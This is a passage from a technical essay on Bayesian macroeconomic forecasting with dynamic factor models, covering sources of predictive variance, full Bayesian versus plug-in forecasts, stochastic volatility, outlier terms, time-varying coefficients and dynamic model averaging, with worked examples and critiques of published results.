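λᵢ φ f(T) + ρᵢ ( yᵢ(T) − λᵢ f(T) )  =  λᵢ (φ − ρᵢ) f(T) + ρᵢ yᵢ(T)
```

If the loading is 0.5, φ is 0.8 and ρᵢ is 0.3, an error of 1 in the estimate of the current factor changes the one-step forecast by 0.25. Without the offset from the idiosyncratic component, it would change the forecast by 0.4. If φ and ρᵢ are equal, the error has no effect on the one-step forecast.

### Where the variance comes from

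A small example shows how much each source of uncertainty contributes. A single factor has coefficient 0.8 and shock variance 1, and the posterior for its current value has mean 2 and variance 0.1. One series loads on it with 0.5, and its idiosyncratic component has variance 0.5 and no autocorrelation. If the forecaster knows all the parameters, the forecast one step ahead is

```
factor:   mean 0.8 × 2 = 1.6        variance 0.8² × 0.1 + 1 = 1.064
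series:   mean 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8      variance 0.5² × 1.064 + 0.5 = 0.766
```

The 90 percent interval is 0.8 ± 1.645 × √0.766, or −0.64 to 2.24. Two steps ahead, the factor has mean 1.28 and variance 1.681, so the series has mean 0.64 and variance 0.920.

Now suppose that the forecaster doesn't know the factor coefficient or the loading, and that their posteriors are independent with standard deviations of 0.1. The variance of the forecast then has two parts:

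```
var( y(T+1) | Y )  =  E[ var( y(T+1) | θ, Y ) ]  +  var( E[ y(T+1) | θ, Y ] )
                          intrinsic variance          extrinsic variance
```

The intrinsic variance is the variance that would remain if the forecaster knew the parameters, averaged over their posterior. The extrinsic variance measures how much the forecast's mean changes from one set of parameters to another. Uncertainty about the current factor is part of the intrinsic variance, because it would remain even with known parameters. In the example, the average of λ² is 0.25 + 0.01 and the average of φ² is 0.64 + 0.01, which gives

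```
intrinsic:  0.26 × (0.65 × 0.1 + 1) + 0.5      = 0.777
extrinsic:  2² × (0.26 × 0.65 − 0.25 × 0.64)   = 0.036
```

The total variance is 0.813, and 4.4 percent of it is extrinsic. The intrinsic part has also risen slightly, from 0.766, because a loading of 0.6 adds more variance than a loading of 0.4 removes. The table divides the total by source, and its fourth row includes both effects of parameter uncertainty.

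| Source | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Future idiosyncratic shocks | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Future factor shocks | 0.250 | 0.410 |
| Current value of the factor | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Parameters | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| Total | 0.813 | 0.984 |

Future shocks account for more than 90 percent of the variance at both horizons. Allowing for unknown parameters widens the one-step interval by only 3 percent, to about −0.68 to 2.28. Omitting the draws of future shocks would narrow it to about 0.42 to 1.18, which would contain the outcome only about a third of the time. This mistake is easy to make because the spread of the forecast means across posterior draws looks like a forecast distribution.

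The extrinsic variance also depends on the state of the economy. If the current factor were at its average of zero, errors in its coefficient and loading would not change the forecast mean. If it were 4, the extrinsic variance would be 0.144, or 16 percent of the total. In principle, parameter uncertainty should matter most in deep recessions and strong booms.

The simulation leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model. Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Forecasting with several macro models*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: about the future given a model and its parameters, about the parameters given a model, and about which model in a set is right. They add a fourth kind for when all the models are false. The draws from one DFM cover only the first two. Averaging over models, as Koop and Potter did for their regressions, adds the third. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in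 *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, give the general version of this averaging, which assumes that the set of models covers all the possibilities.

Disagreement between models, which a single model's predictive variance omits, can be as large as the extrinsic variance, the part due to parameter uncertainty. When Amisano and Geweke averaged the forecasts of a DFM and two other models, disagreement between the models made up 4 to 7 percent of the total variance, and parameter uncertainty within them made up 5 to 6 percent. Correcting for the small number of models raises the share from disagreement to 6 to 10 percent.

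### A test of full Bayesian against plug-in forecasts

An extrinsic share of about 4 percent suggests that a forecaster could plug in one good estimate of the parameters and lose little. Amisano and Geweke tested this with four models. They used the 12-series DFM described earlier, a DSGE model of the US economy, and two VARs with four lags and a Minnesota prior, one with consumption, investment, GDP and wages in levels and the other with their growth rates. All four models forecast the same seven series: growth in consumption, investment, GDP and wages, hours worked, inflation, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

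They forecast one quarter ahead for each of the 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011, re-estimating every model each time on data from 1951 through the quarter before the forecast. They used the revised data available in February 2012. The full Bayesian forecast averaged over the posterior draws, while the plug-in forecast used only the posterior mode, the single most probable set of parameter values. The table shows the joint log scores for the seven outcomes, summed over all quarters, and the range of the extrinsic share across the seven series.

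| Model | Parameters | Full Bayesian | Plug-in | Gain | Extrinsic share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFM | 99 | −1083.86 | −1135.10 | 51.24 | 4 to 6% |
| DSGE model | 39 | −1097.03 | −1128.23 | 31.20 | 2 to 4% |
| VAR in growth rates | 231 | −1122.43 | −1265.46 | 143.03 | 8 to 10% |
| VAR in levels | 231 | −1146.87 | −1306.41 | 159.54 | 12 to 14% |

A gain of 51.24 points over 184 quarters means the full Bayesian DFM gave the outcomes a density 32 percent higher than the plug-in version did in a typical quarter. The corresponding gains are 18.5 percent for the DSGE model and 118 percent for the VAR in growth rates. The gains rise with the extrinsic share, as expected if parameter uncertainty causes them.

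These scores come from the April 2012 draft. Amisano and Geweke's slides from May 2012 give the same scores for the DFM, the DSGE model and the VAR in growth rates, and the 2013 ECB working paper repeats the draft's average gain of 50.4 percent across those three models. The article was published in 2017, and its abstract again recommends full Bayesian forecasts over those based on the posterior mode but gives no figures.

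The gains are much too large for extrinsic variance alone to explain. Suppose a model's full Bayesian distribution is correct and normal, and 5 percent of its variance is extrinsic. A plug-in forecast with the right mean but only the other 95 percent of the variance loses about 0.0007 points per series per quarter on average. If the errors are independent across series, that comes to about one point over seven series and 184 quarters, compared with the DFM's gain of 51.

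The rest comes mainly from quarters in which the outcomes were far from all the models' predictions. The full Bayesian densities had about the same centres as the plug-in densities but were systematically wider. In the small example, where the two variances are 0.813 and 0.766, the wider density's log score is 0.03 lower if the outcome is exactly at the mean and 0.46 higher if it is four standard deviations away. A few extreme quarters can therefore outweigh a long run of ordinary ones. Amisano and Geweke's quarter-by-quarter plots of the scores show this pattern for all four models. They found little sign of the example's other effect, that the extrinsic variance rises when the recent past is unusual.

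In Amisano and Geweke's calibration tests, outlying outcomes occurred more often than the models implied, so any extra width in the predictive distributions helped. The posterior mode may also have understated the error variances, because it describes the parameters that fit best and the earliest forecasts used only 60 quarters of data. The full Bayesian forecasts were better partly because they compensated for the models' faulty assumption of normal shocks with constant variances.

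The results by period support this explanation. The table shows the gain from full Bayesian forecasting, in points of log score.

| Model | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFM | 40.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| DSGE model | 33.3 | −2.7 | 0.6 |
| VAR in growth rates | 143.7 | −7.9 | 7.2 |
| VAR in levels | 154.1 | −6.3 | 11.7 |

Nearly all the gain from using full Bayesian forecasts instead of plug-in ones came before 1985. From 1985 to 2007, the plug-in forecasts of the DSGE model and both VARs scored better. The standard deviation of GDP growth fell from 1.09 percentage points in the earlier period to 0.53 in the later one. A model with constant variances, estimated partly on 1970s data, probably gave intervals that were already too wide, and including parameter uncertainty widened them further. The DFM still gained slightly from the full Bayesian approach. Its intervals for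 consumption growth were narrower than those of the other models, which may be why the extra width hurt its score less.

A forecaster who already has the posterior draws should use all of them, since doing so takes almost no extra computation and the losses in the calm period were small. But the 32 percent gain is probably a poor guide to what a DFM with changing volatility would gain, because such a model already assigns more probability to large shocks in turbulent times.

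### Several series and whole paths

Each posterior draw gives a joint future for all the series, which many of users' questions depend on. If we add a second series to the example, with loading 1 and idiosyncratic variance 0.3, and again take the parameters as known, its one-step-ahead forecast has mean 1.6 and variance 1.364. Because both series depend on the same factor, their forecast errors have covariance 0.5 × 1 × 1.064 = 0.532 and correlation 0.52.

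The sum of the two series then has mean 2.4 and variance 0.766 + 1.364 + 2 × 0.532, or 3.19. Treating the series as independent omits the covariance and gives a variance of 2.13. The correct 90 percent interval for the sum runs from −0.5 to 5.3, while the interval that assumes independence runs from 0 to 4.8 and contains the outcome only 82 percent of the time. Adding the two series within each path before sorting the results avoids this mistake.

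Outcomes at different dates are also dependent. The chance that the first series is below zero is 18 percent next quarter and 25 percent the quarter after. Multiplying these gives a 4.6 percent chance that it is below zero in both quarters, but the true figure is 6.8 percent because a bad factor shock next quarter carries over into the following one. The share of simulated paths that are below zero in both quarters gives this probability directly.

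Published forecasts often show a fan chart, a shaded band made of separate intervals for each date. Each interval covers only its own date, so a 90 percent band generally contains the whole future path with less than 90 percent probability. In the example, the first eight quarters all fall inside their 90 percent intervals only about half the time. If the forecast errors were independent over time, the figure would be 0.9⁸, or 43 percent.

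To build a band for the whole path, the forecaster computes each simulated path's largest deviation from the forecast mean, measured in standard deviations for the date at which it occurs. The 90th percentile of these maxima is the number of standard deviations the band extends on each side of the mean. In the example it is about 2.5 instead of 1.645, so the joint band is about 50% wider than the separate intervals. The joint band suits questions such as whether inflation will stay within a given range throughout the next two years, but it is needlessly wide for a question about one date.

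### Simulation error in the tails

Quantiles estimated from a finite number of draws have simulation error. If the true probability below a point is 5 percent, the share of 10,000 independent simulated values that fall below it has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.002. With 1,000 values it is 0.007. The lower end of the one-step interval in the example, −0.68, therefore has a standard error of 0.02 with 10,000 values and 0.06 with 1,000. The ends of a 99 percent interval are less precise, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.14, because few simulated values fall that far out.

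A forecaster can reduce this error without more posterior draws. Given the parameters and the current factor, the next value of a series has a normal distribution with a known mean mₛ and variance Vₛ. Instead of drawing one value from each of these distributions, the forecaster can average the distributions themselves:

```
P( y(T+1) ≤ x | Y )  ≈  (1/S) Σₛ N( (x − mₛ) / √Vₛ )
```

Here N(·) is the standard normal distribution function. The lower end of a 90 percent interval is the x at which the average equals 0.05, which a simple search finds quickly. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, call this the mixture-of-parameters method and say that simulating outcomes adds "more randomness than necessary". The method performed particularly well in their simulations and in an application to economic data.

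In the example, averaging the distributions over 10,000 independent draws gives a tail probability with a standard error of about 0.0002, compared with 0.0022 for simulated outcomes. With an inefficiency factor of 49, as in the earlier example of slow mixing, the standard error rises to about 0.0014 for the averaged distributions and 0.0026 for simulated outcomes.

Averaging requires a formula for the distribution given the parameters, which usually doesn't exist for a quantity such as the lowest value of GDP over the next two years. In that case, the forecaster can simulate several futures from each posterior draw. Ten futures per draw would reduce the error from 0.0026 to 0.0016, and simulating them takes much less computing time than running the sampler longer.

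Another shortcut, which Krüger and colleagues list among the common methods, is to use a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the simulated values. This would do little harm in the example, but in general it discards any skewness and the heavier tails that come from averaging over different variances, so it is a poor choice for forecasting rare events.

### Forecasts that assume a path

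Policymakers often ask what the forecast would be if the central bank's interest rate, or the price of oil, followed a particular path. Bańbura, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *Conditional forecasts and scenario analysis with vector autoregressions for large cross-sections*, answer such questions with the Kalman filter. They add the assumed future values to the data set and treat the future values of all the other series as missing observations. Each draw then takes four steps:

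1. Draw the parameters from their posterior.
2. Draw the path of the factors through date T + H with a simulation smoother, given the past data and the assumed values.
3. Draw the future idiosyncratic components of the other series, given those of the series with assumed values. In an exact DFM they are independent, so this is an ordinary draw.
4. Add the common and idiosyncratic components.

Suppose in the example that the second series will be 3 next quarter, well above its forecast of 1.6. The filter attributes most of the surprise to the factor, whose expected value next quarter rises from 1.6 to 2.7. The forecast for the first series rises from 0.8 to 1.35, and its variance falls from 0.766 to 0.558. The first series' forecast for two quarters ahead rises from 0.64 to 1.08, because the higher factor persists.

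If the assumed path is real information, such as a policy rate the central bank has announced, it should also affect the parameters. Bańbura and colleagues suggest repeating the steps and treating the latest simulated values as data when drawing the parameters. For a purely hypothetical scenario, a forecaster might reasonably keep the original posterior.

The usual method for VARs, which Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha published in 1999, draws all future shocks at once, subject to the assumed path. For 26 series and 12 quarters, it decomposes a 312 × 312 matrix. The Kalman filter works through one quarter at a time, so its largest matrix does not grow with the horizon.

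Bańbura and colleagues tried the approach on 26 quarterly series for the euro area, using two Bayesian VARs and a DFM with three factors. They estimated the models on data up to the end of 2007 and then supplied the actual later paths of GDP, consumer prices and the policy rate. The forecasts for most of the other series stayed close to what happened, even during the financial crisis, except for broad money and some categories of loans. This is good evidence that the links between the series were fairly stable, but not that anyone could have forecast the crisis, since the models already had the path of GDP. They estimated the DFM's parameters by maximum likelihood, so it was a plug-in model.

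A conditional forecast of this kind does not measure the effect of a policy. If the scenario has a higher interest rate, the filter infers the factor values that usually accompany higher rates. These may describe a strong economy, so the forecast for output could rise. To estimate the effect of a deliberate rate increase, the forecaster has to identify the policy shock and let only that shock produce the assumed path. Bańbura and colleagues show how to do this by changing the covariance matrix of the factor shocks.

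### Counts instead of continuous data

Some series are counts, such as the number of companies that default each month. A normal distribution fits small counts poorly because it allows fractions and negative numbers. The forecaster can keep the factors and the simulation but add a final step that computes a probability from the factors and uses it to draw a count.

Mori and Hisakado (2026), in *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Multi-Sector Default Count Data Generates Posterior-Implied Copulas*, do this for corporate defaults in 13 sectors, using monthly data from Standard & Poor's for 1981 to 2021. In sector s, with N companies at risk, the model is

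```
defaults(t, s) ~ binomial( N(t, s), p(t, s) )
p(t, s) = Φ( μ(s) + λ(s)′ f(t) + e(t, s) )
```

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and μ(s) sets the sector's average risk. The idiosyncratic component e(t, s) has no autocorrelation, and each factor follows its own one-lag autoregression. Mori and Hisakado set the loadings to the leading eigenvectors of the sectors' correlation matrix, so the sampler doesn't have to estimate them.

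Forecasting the coming year's defaults starts with simulating the factors and the idiosyncratic terms for 12 months from each posterior draw, which gives 12 monthly default probabilities for each sector. A company survives the year only if it survives every month, so the annual default probability is one minus the product of the monthly survival probabilities. The next step is to draw each sector's defaults for the year from a binomial distribution with that probability and the sector's number of companies at the start of the year. Sectors share the same simulated factors, so their defaults tend to rise together.

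Uncertainty about the default probability can matter more than the randomness of the defaults themselves. Suppose a sector has 500 companies and an expected annual default probability of 2.4 percent, or 12 expected defaults. If the probability were known exactly, the standard deviation of the count would be 3.4. If the probability itself has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, the standard deviation of the count is 6.9.

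Mori and Hisakado compared one-factor and two-factor versions with two models that have constant default rates, a plain binomial and a beta-binomial, which allows extra random variation in the default probability. They estimated the dynamic models on rolling windows of 120 or 240 months and recomputed the loadings from each window alone. The constant-rate models had an unfair advantage because Mori and Hisakado chose the window length for those models after seeing the results. The table shows results for the total number of defaults in a year. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far a forecast distribution is from the outcome, in units of defaults, and lower is better.

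| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals, 120 months | 240 months | CRPS, 120 months | 240 months | Forecast standard deviation, 120 months | 240 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0% | 0% | 65.6 | 79.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Beta-binomial | 50% | 60% | 32.0 | 36.3 | 26.4 | 30.5 |
| One factor | 80% | 75% | 20.7 | 23.5 | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| Two factors | 80% | 90% | 21.2 | 23.7 | 32.7 | 37.4 |

The dynamic models have about a third less error than the beta-binomial and better coverage, though three of their four coverage figures are below 90 percent. The coverage figures are imprecise because a 240-month window leaves only 20 separate years to forecast, so the difference between 75 and 90 percent coverage is three years.

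The plain binomial results look wrong. When default probabilities are small, the variance of a binomial count is almost equal to its mean. The data contain about 60 defaults a year, so the standard deviation of an annual forecast should be near 8. The standard deviation of 2.4 corresponds to a mean of about 6, which is close to the number of defaults in a single month. Mori and Hisakado probably compared a one-month forecast from this baseline with a full year's defaults. The beta-binomial is therefore the more useful comparison, and the dynamic models do substantially better than it in both windows.

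## Letting volatility and coefficients change over time

In Amisano and Geweke's data, the standard deviation of US GDP growth fell from 1.09 to 0.53 percentage points after 1984. A model with constant variances, fitted to equal amounts of data from both periods, would estimate a standard deviation of about 0.86 and give 90 percent intervals of 1.41 points on either side of the forecast. These intervals would contain about 80 percent of outcomes in the earlier period and 99 percent in the later one. Because the average is about 90 percent, coverage over the whole sample would not reveal the problem.

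Forecasters can let the shock variances, the coefficients, or both change over time. Letting the variances change is safer because it improves the forecast intervals and adds relatively little uncertainty.

### Stochastic volatility

In a model with stochastic volatility, each error variance follows its own random process. The usual choice is a random walk in the logarithm of the variance, written ℓ here, for every factor shock and every idiosyncratic shock:

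```
ηⱼ(t) = exp( ℓⱼ(t)/2 ) uⱼ(t)        ℓⱼ(t) = ℓⱼ(t−1) + ωⱼ ζⱼ(t)
εᵢ(t) = exp( ℓᵢ(t)/2 ) uᵢ(t)        ℓᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ(t−1) + ωᵢ ζᵢ(t)
```

The u and ζ terms are independent standard normal draws, and ω sets how fast the log-variances change. With ω at 0.2, a shock's standard deviation typically changes by about 10 percent a quarter. Two factors and 100 series over 240 quarters add 24,480 unknown log-variances. The modeller also has to fix the scale of each factor again, for example by setting its first log-variance to zero.

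Once the log-variances are known, the Gibbs sampler described earlier needs only one change: exp(ℓᵢ(t)) replaces σᵢ² at each date. Noisy quarters then count for less in the regressions and in the Kalman filter. To draw the log-variances, the sampler squares each shock and takes logarithms:

```
log εᵢ(t)² = ℓᵢ(t) + log uᵢ(t)²
```

This is a state-space model with ℓ as the state, but its error, log u², is not normal. It has mean −1.27, variance 4.93 and a long left tail. In 1998 Sangjoon Kim, Neil Shephard and Siddhartha Chib approximated it with a mixture of seven normal distributions, which leads to three new steps in place of the old draw of σᵢ²:

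1. **Labels.** For each shock at each date, draw which of the seven normals its log u² came from.
2. **Log-variances.** Given the labels, the model is linear and normal, so draw the whole path of ℓ with the same forward and backward passes as the factor path.
3. **Speed of change.** Draw each ω² from an inverse gamma distribution, given the changes in ℓ.

The sampler has to draw the labels after the loadings and factors and just before the log-variances, because the draws of the loadings and factors don't depend on the labels. Koop and Korobilis amended their code because of the 2013 correction on this point.

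To forecast, each simulated path also carries its log-variances forward:

```
for h = 1, …, H:
    ℓ(T+h) = ℓ(T+h−1) + ω ζ          ζ ~ N(0, 1)
    draw the shock at T+h from N( 0, exp(ℓ(T+h)) )
```

Letting volatility drift makes the forecast distribution wider and gives it fatter tails. If the log-variance follows a random walk whose quarterly steps have a standard deviation, ω, of 0.2, the average variance of a shock eight quarters ahead is 17 percent higher than today's. The chance that the shock exceeds three of today's standard deviations in either direction rises from 0.27 percent to about 1.25 percent, because volatility rises along some paths. The average variance grows without limit under a random walk, reaching 2.2 times today's after ten years. An autoregression that pulls the log-variance back to a long-run level avoids this, so it is better for long horizons.

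In Chan and Zhang's matrix model with changing volatility, the 90 percent bands for US and German GDP growth widened only modestly one quarter ahead, but the one-year-ahead bands widened much more around 2008–09 and 2020–22. Such bands widen only after the first large errors, so stochastic volatility gives little protection in the first quarter of a crisis.

### Fat tails, outliers and the pandemic

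The pandemic quarters of 2020 were extreme enough to distort models with constant variances. If a series with a standard deviation of one and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5 fell by 10 and then rose by 9 after 240 ordinary quarters, least squares would estimate the coefficient at about 0.07, because those two quarters would outweigh most of the sample. The estimated variance would also rise sharply and stay high.

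Stochastic volatility limits the effect of extreme observations on the coefficient estimates by giving them less weight. But as *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) explains, it assumes that changes in volatility are highly persistent, whereas an extreme observation should reflect a temporary spike. With ω at 0.2, a single shock of ten standard deviations would raise the estimated standard deviation to about 2.7 times its previous level. After four ordinary quarters it would still be about 2.3 times that level, making the forecast intervals far too wide.

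The remedy is an extra term that affects one date only:

```
ε(t) = o(t) · exp( ℓ(t)/2 ) · u(t)
```

Fat-tailed errors, usually from a Student's t distribution, correspond to an o(t) that varies a little every quarter and occasionally a lot. With an outlier term, o(t) instead equals 1 in ordinary quarters and, with a small probability, takes a value between 2 and an upper limit. Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens adapted the outlier term from earlier work by Stock and Watson, and raised the upper limit to 20 because of the pandemic. If outliers have a prior probability of 2 percent and their sizes are spread evenly from 2 to 20, a ten-standard-deviation shock is thousands of times more likely to be an outlier than the start of a turbulent period. The log-variance and the width of later forecast intervals then hardly change.

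*Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) finds that an outlier term also helps to explain extreme observations in pre-pandemic data, even when volatility can change. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) finds that stochastic volatility with flexible, non-normal shocks gave better density forecasts of US inflation, GDP growth and unemployment over 1977–2022 than stochastic volatility with normal shocks.

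Those results are for VARs, but the same terms can be added to a DFM. Antolín-Díaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2021), in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, add changing variances and fat tails to a DFM and still estimate it with the Kalman filter and Gibbs sampling. *Nowcasting Economic Activity with Fat tails and Outliers* reports that outlier terms improved a DFM's accuracy by 44 percent during major crises, though there have been few such crises. Outlier terms carry the opposite risk to stochastic volatility. If a large shock begins a turbulent period, the model will at first treat it as an outlier, and the next intervals will be too narrow.

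### When volatility also moves the forecast

In the models so far, higher volatility widens the interval but leaves its centre where it was. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, let it move the centre too. They model 20 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2024 with a four-lag VAR, plus three factors that capture shared movements within the quarter:

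```
y(t) = B₁ y(t−1) + … + B₄ y(t−4) + B f(t) + S(t) β + S(t) u(t)
```

S(t) is a diagonal matrix of the idiosyncratic standard deviations, and β measures how much each series' mean depends on its own standard deviation. The log-variances follow stationary autoregressions. The model also allows leverage, a correlation between a shock and the next change in volatility. For the factor that follows real activity, this correlation is about −0.38, so volatility tends to rise after activity falls. Simulated bad paths therefore become more volatile than good ones, which skews forecasts beyond one quarter towards bad outcomes.

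The estimates of β were clearly negative for seven real-activity series. For GDP the estimate was −0.19, so if the idiosyncratic standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1 in standardised units, expected growth would fall by about 0.09 standard deviations.

To forecast, Hiraki and colleagues simulate a path of future log-variances from each posterior draw. Given that path, the forecast is normal, so they compute its mean and variance exactly and average over the draws. They compared the forecasts with those of a 20-variable VAR that also has stochastic volatility, re-estimating every model each quarter from 2000 to 2024. The table gives the percentage reduction in squared error one quarter ahead for the version with volatility in the mean and leverage. A negative number means the VAR was better.

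| Series | Normal quarters | 2008–09 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 6 | −14 | −12 |
| Industrial production | −23 | 0 | −25 |
| Unemployment rate | −12 | −5 | −14 |
| Consumer prices | −8 | 6 | 30 |
| Hourly earnings | 4 | 39 | 19 |
| Federal funds rate | −36 | 52 | 46 |
| 3-month Treasury spread | 36 | 70 | 82 |
| 5-year Treasury spread | 17 | 75 | 64 |
| Corporate bond spread | 14 | 46 | 66 |

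Forecasts of interest rate spreads improved in every period, and forecasts of prices and wages improved in both crises. Forecasts of real activity mostly got worse. The crisis columns cover only eight quarters each, and the 52 percent improvement for the federal funds rate is not statistically significant. Four quarters ahead, the model's squared error for that rate in 2008–09 was almost twice the VAR's. Over the whole period, the model's one-quarter-ahead errors were significantly smaller at the 5 percent level for only three of the 20 series.

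The term that gives the model its name contributed little. Without it, the gain for the federal funds rate in 2008–09 was 57 percent, and most other figures changed by only a few points. The persistence of the factors mattered more, hurting GDP forecasts in 2020–21 but helping them in 2008–09. In 2020–21, a version whose factors had no persistence beat the VAR by 6 percent for GDP, probably because a persistent factor carried the collapse forward into the forecast for the quarter of the rebound. In 2008–09, the same version's squared error for GDP was more than twice the VAR's. An outlier term might have improved the pandemic forecasts without worsening those for 2008–09, but Hiraki and colleagues did not include one.

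The evidence for better density forecasts is weaker still. Hiraki and colleagues conclude that their models describe the whole predictive density more accurately than the VAR, and their plots of cumulative log scores show gains for interest rates and prices in the crises. But they also ran a test that removes, for each series and horizon, the models that are significantly worse than the best. Using log scores for 20 series at two horizons, the VAR remained in 37 of 40 cases, as did the model with volatility in the mean. Once both models have stochastic volatility, their predictive densities are hard to distinguish with these data.

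### Changing coefficients

The relationships between series may change too. Koop and Korobilis covered a FAVAR with time-varying parameters in their 2010 monograph, and Korobilis later used one to study monetary policy. A version from Koop and Korobilis, in *A New Index of Financial Conditions*, has 20 financial series x(t), three macroeconomic series y(t) and one factor f(t), which serves as the index:

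```
x(t)            = Λʸ(t) y(t) + Λᶠ(t) f(t) + v(t)
[ y(t), f(t) ]′ = c(t) + B₁(t) [ y(t−1), f(t−1) ]′ + … + B₄(t) [ y(t−4), f(t−4) ]′ + ε(t)
```

Every loading and coefficient follows its own random walk. There are 80 loadings and 68 VAR coefficients in each quarter, or about 31,000 values over the 209 quarters from 1960 to 2012. The random walk is a prior that keeps neighbouring values close, but the sizes of the changes are also unknown. For the VAR coefficients alone, a full covariance matrix of the changes has 2,346 distinct entries.

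Letting the coefficients change over time in principle adds only one block to the Gibbs sampler. Given the factors and the variances, the coefficients are the states of a linear state-space model, so the sampler can draw their whole paths the same way it draws the factors. Each simulated forecast path must then also let the coefficients drift, which can widen long-horizon intervals a great deal. For example, if a factor's autoregressive coefficient is now 0.95 and follows a random walk whose quarterly changes have a standard deviation of 0.02, it has a 19 percent chance of being above one in two years, which would make the factor's path explosive. Koop (2013), in *Using VARs and TVP-VARs with Many Macroeconomic Variables*, warns that the coefficients can drift into this explosive range without a tight prior on the size of their changes.

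Computing time is the other obstacle. Koop estimates that 10,000 draws for a time-varying VAR with only three variables take about an hour, so forecasts from 100 origins would take 100 hours. Averaging over many such models by simulation is therefore infeasible.

### Forgetting factors

Koop and Korobilis avoid simulation with forgetting factors, a method that Adrian Raftery, Miroslav Kárný and Pavel Ettler had applied to a steel rolling mill. Take a regression of y(t) on predictors z(t), with coefficients that have mean b(t−1) and covariance P(t−1) given the data so far. The Kalman filter would add the covariance of the coefficient changes, Q, to P(t−1) before each new observation. The forgetting method divides by a number δ just below one instead:

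```
predict    R(t) = P(t−1) / δ                      (replaces P(t−1) + Q)
forecast   y(t) ~ N( z(t)′b(t−1),  H(t) + z(t)′R(t)z(t) )
update     K(t) = R(t) z(t) / ( H(t) + z(t)′R(t)z(t) )
           b(t) = b(t−1) + K(t) ( y(t) − z(t)′b(t−1) )
           P(t) = R(t) − K(t) z(t)′R(t)
```

Q no longer has to be estimated, and one pass through the data gives the forecast for every date. An observation j periods old has weight δʲ, so a δ of 0.99 works like a window of about 100 observations and a δ of 0.95 like one of about 20. A δ of one gives constant coefficients. For the error variance H(t), the forecaster uses a weighted average of past squared errors that favors recent ones, such as 0.94 times the previous estimate plus 0.06 times the latest squared error.

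The forecast variance includes uncertainty about the current coefficients, through the term z(t)′R(t)z(t). It omits uncertainty about the error variance, about δ, and about the estimated factors, which the recursion treats as data. The method also doesn't simulate future volatility, so each model's one-step density is normal, without the fat tails that stochastic volatility produces. Cubadda, Grassi and Guardabascio (2024), in *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model*, use forgetting factors in a related model of 25 US series and acknowledge that it is difficult to establish their estimator's theoretical properties. Koop reports that forgetting factors and full simulation gave similar results in one small example where full simulation was possible.

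Forecasts also become less certain when the coefficients are allowed to change faster. Once the filter has settled down, uncertainty about the coefficients of a regression with m predictors adds roughly m(1 − δ)/δ times the error variance to the forecast variance. With 19 coefficients, that is 19 percent of the error variance when δ is 0.99 and 100 percent when δ is 0.95, so at 0.95 uncertainty about the coefficients adds as much as the shocks do. With seven coefficients, the figures are 7 and 37 percent.

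### Changing the model weights

Small models are therefore attractive, but the best small model may change over time. Dynamic model averaging extends the forgetting idea to the weights of a set of models. If w(t) is the weight of model k after the data for date t, the two steps are

```
before date t:   wₖ(t|t−1) ∝ wₖ(t−1)^α
after date t:    wₖ(t)     ∝ wₖ(t|t−1) · pₖ( y(t) | past data )
```

where pₖ is the density that model k gave to the outcome. An α of one gives ordinary Bayesian model averaging. A smaller α pulls the weights towards equality before each new observation, so that a model with a poor record can recover. At an α of 0.95, a weight of one in a million nearly doubles each period even without any new evidence in its favour.

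Koop and Korobilis (2009), in *UK Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, tested this on 139 monthly series from 1990 to 2008. They sorted the series into eight blocks (international, output, prices, demand, financial, housing, money and labour) and extracted one principal component from each. Every model includes two lags of the target, and each of the eight factors can be included or left out, which gives 256 models. The targets are growth in industrial production and annual consumer price inflation. The table shows log scores summed over the 201 months from March 1992, with both forgetting factors set to 0.99 where coefficients or weights can change.

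| Method | Output, 1 month | 12 months | Inflation, 1 month | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights and coefficients | −200.7 | −226.9 | −13.1 | −270.9 |
| Changing weights only | −202.0 | −227.4 | −14.6 | −287.5 |
| Ordinary Bayesian averaging | −206.3 | −228.6 | −21.4 | −301.5 |
| All eight factors, changing coefficients | −228.5 | −265.8 | −22.7 | −280.2 |
| No factors, changing coefficients | −207.2 | −232.1 | −10.5 | −567.1 |

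The model with all eight factors forecast output poorly, as would be expected with 19 coefficients to estimate. For output, and for inflation one month ahead, most of the gain over ordinary averaging came from letting the weights change over time. Letting the coefficients change mattered mainly for inflation a year ahead.

The model weights changed a great deal over time. For output, most of the weight went to models with one or two factors, and even models that included the output factor, the most useful one, rarely had much more than half the total. For inflation, the price and money factors were at times in nearly every model with appreciable weight. The money factor mattered at every horizon after 2000. The labour factor, which includes unemployment, helped to forecast inflation a year ahead only after 1998, a change that a Phillips curve with fixed coefficients would have missed.

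The forgetting factor mattered more than the choice between most of these methods. When Koop and Korobilis lowered both factors from 0.99 to 0.95, the log score for inflation 12 months ahead improved from −270.9 to −170.7, and the squared error fell by two thirds. They had fixed 0.99 in advance, which was the right procedure. But the improvement is suspiciously large. At every horizon, their formulas update the coefficients with outcomes up to the month before the target, although a forecaster looking 12 months ahead would not yet have the last 11 of those outcomes. If their programs did the same, the reported accuracy at longer horizons is too high, especially with fast forgetting.

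### The financial conditions index

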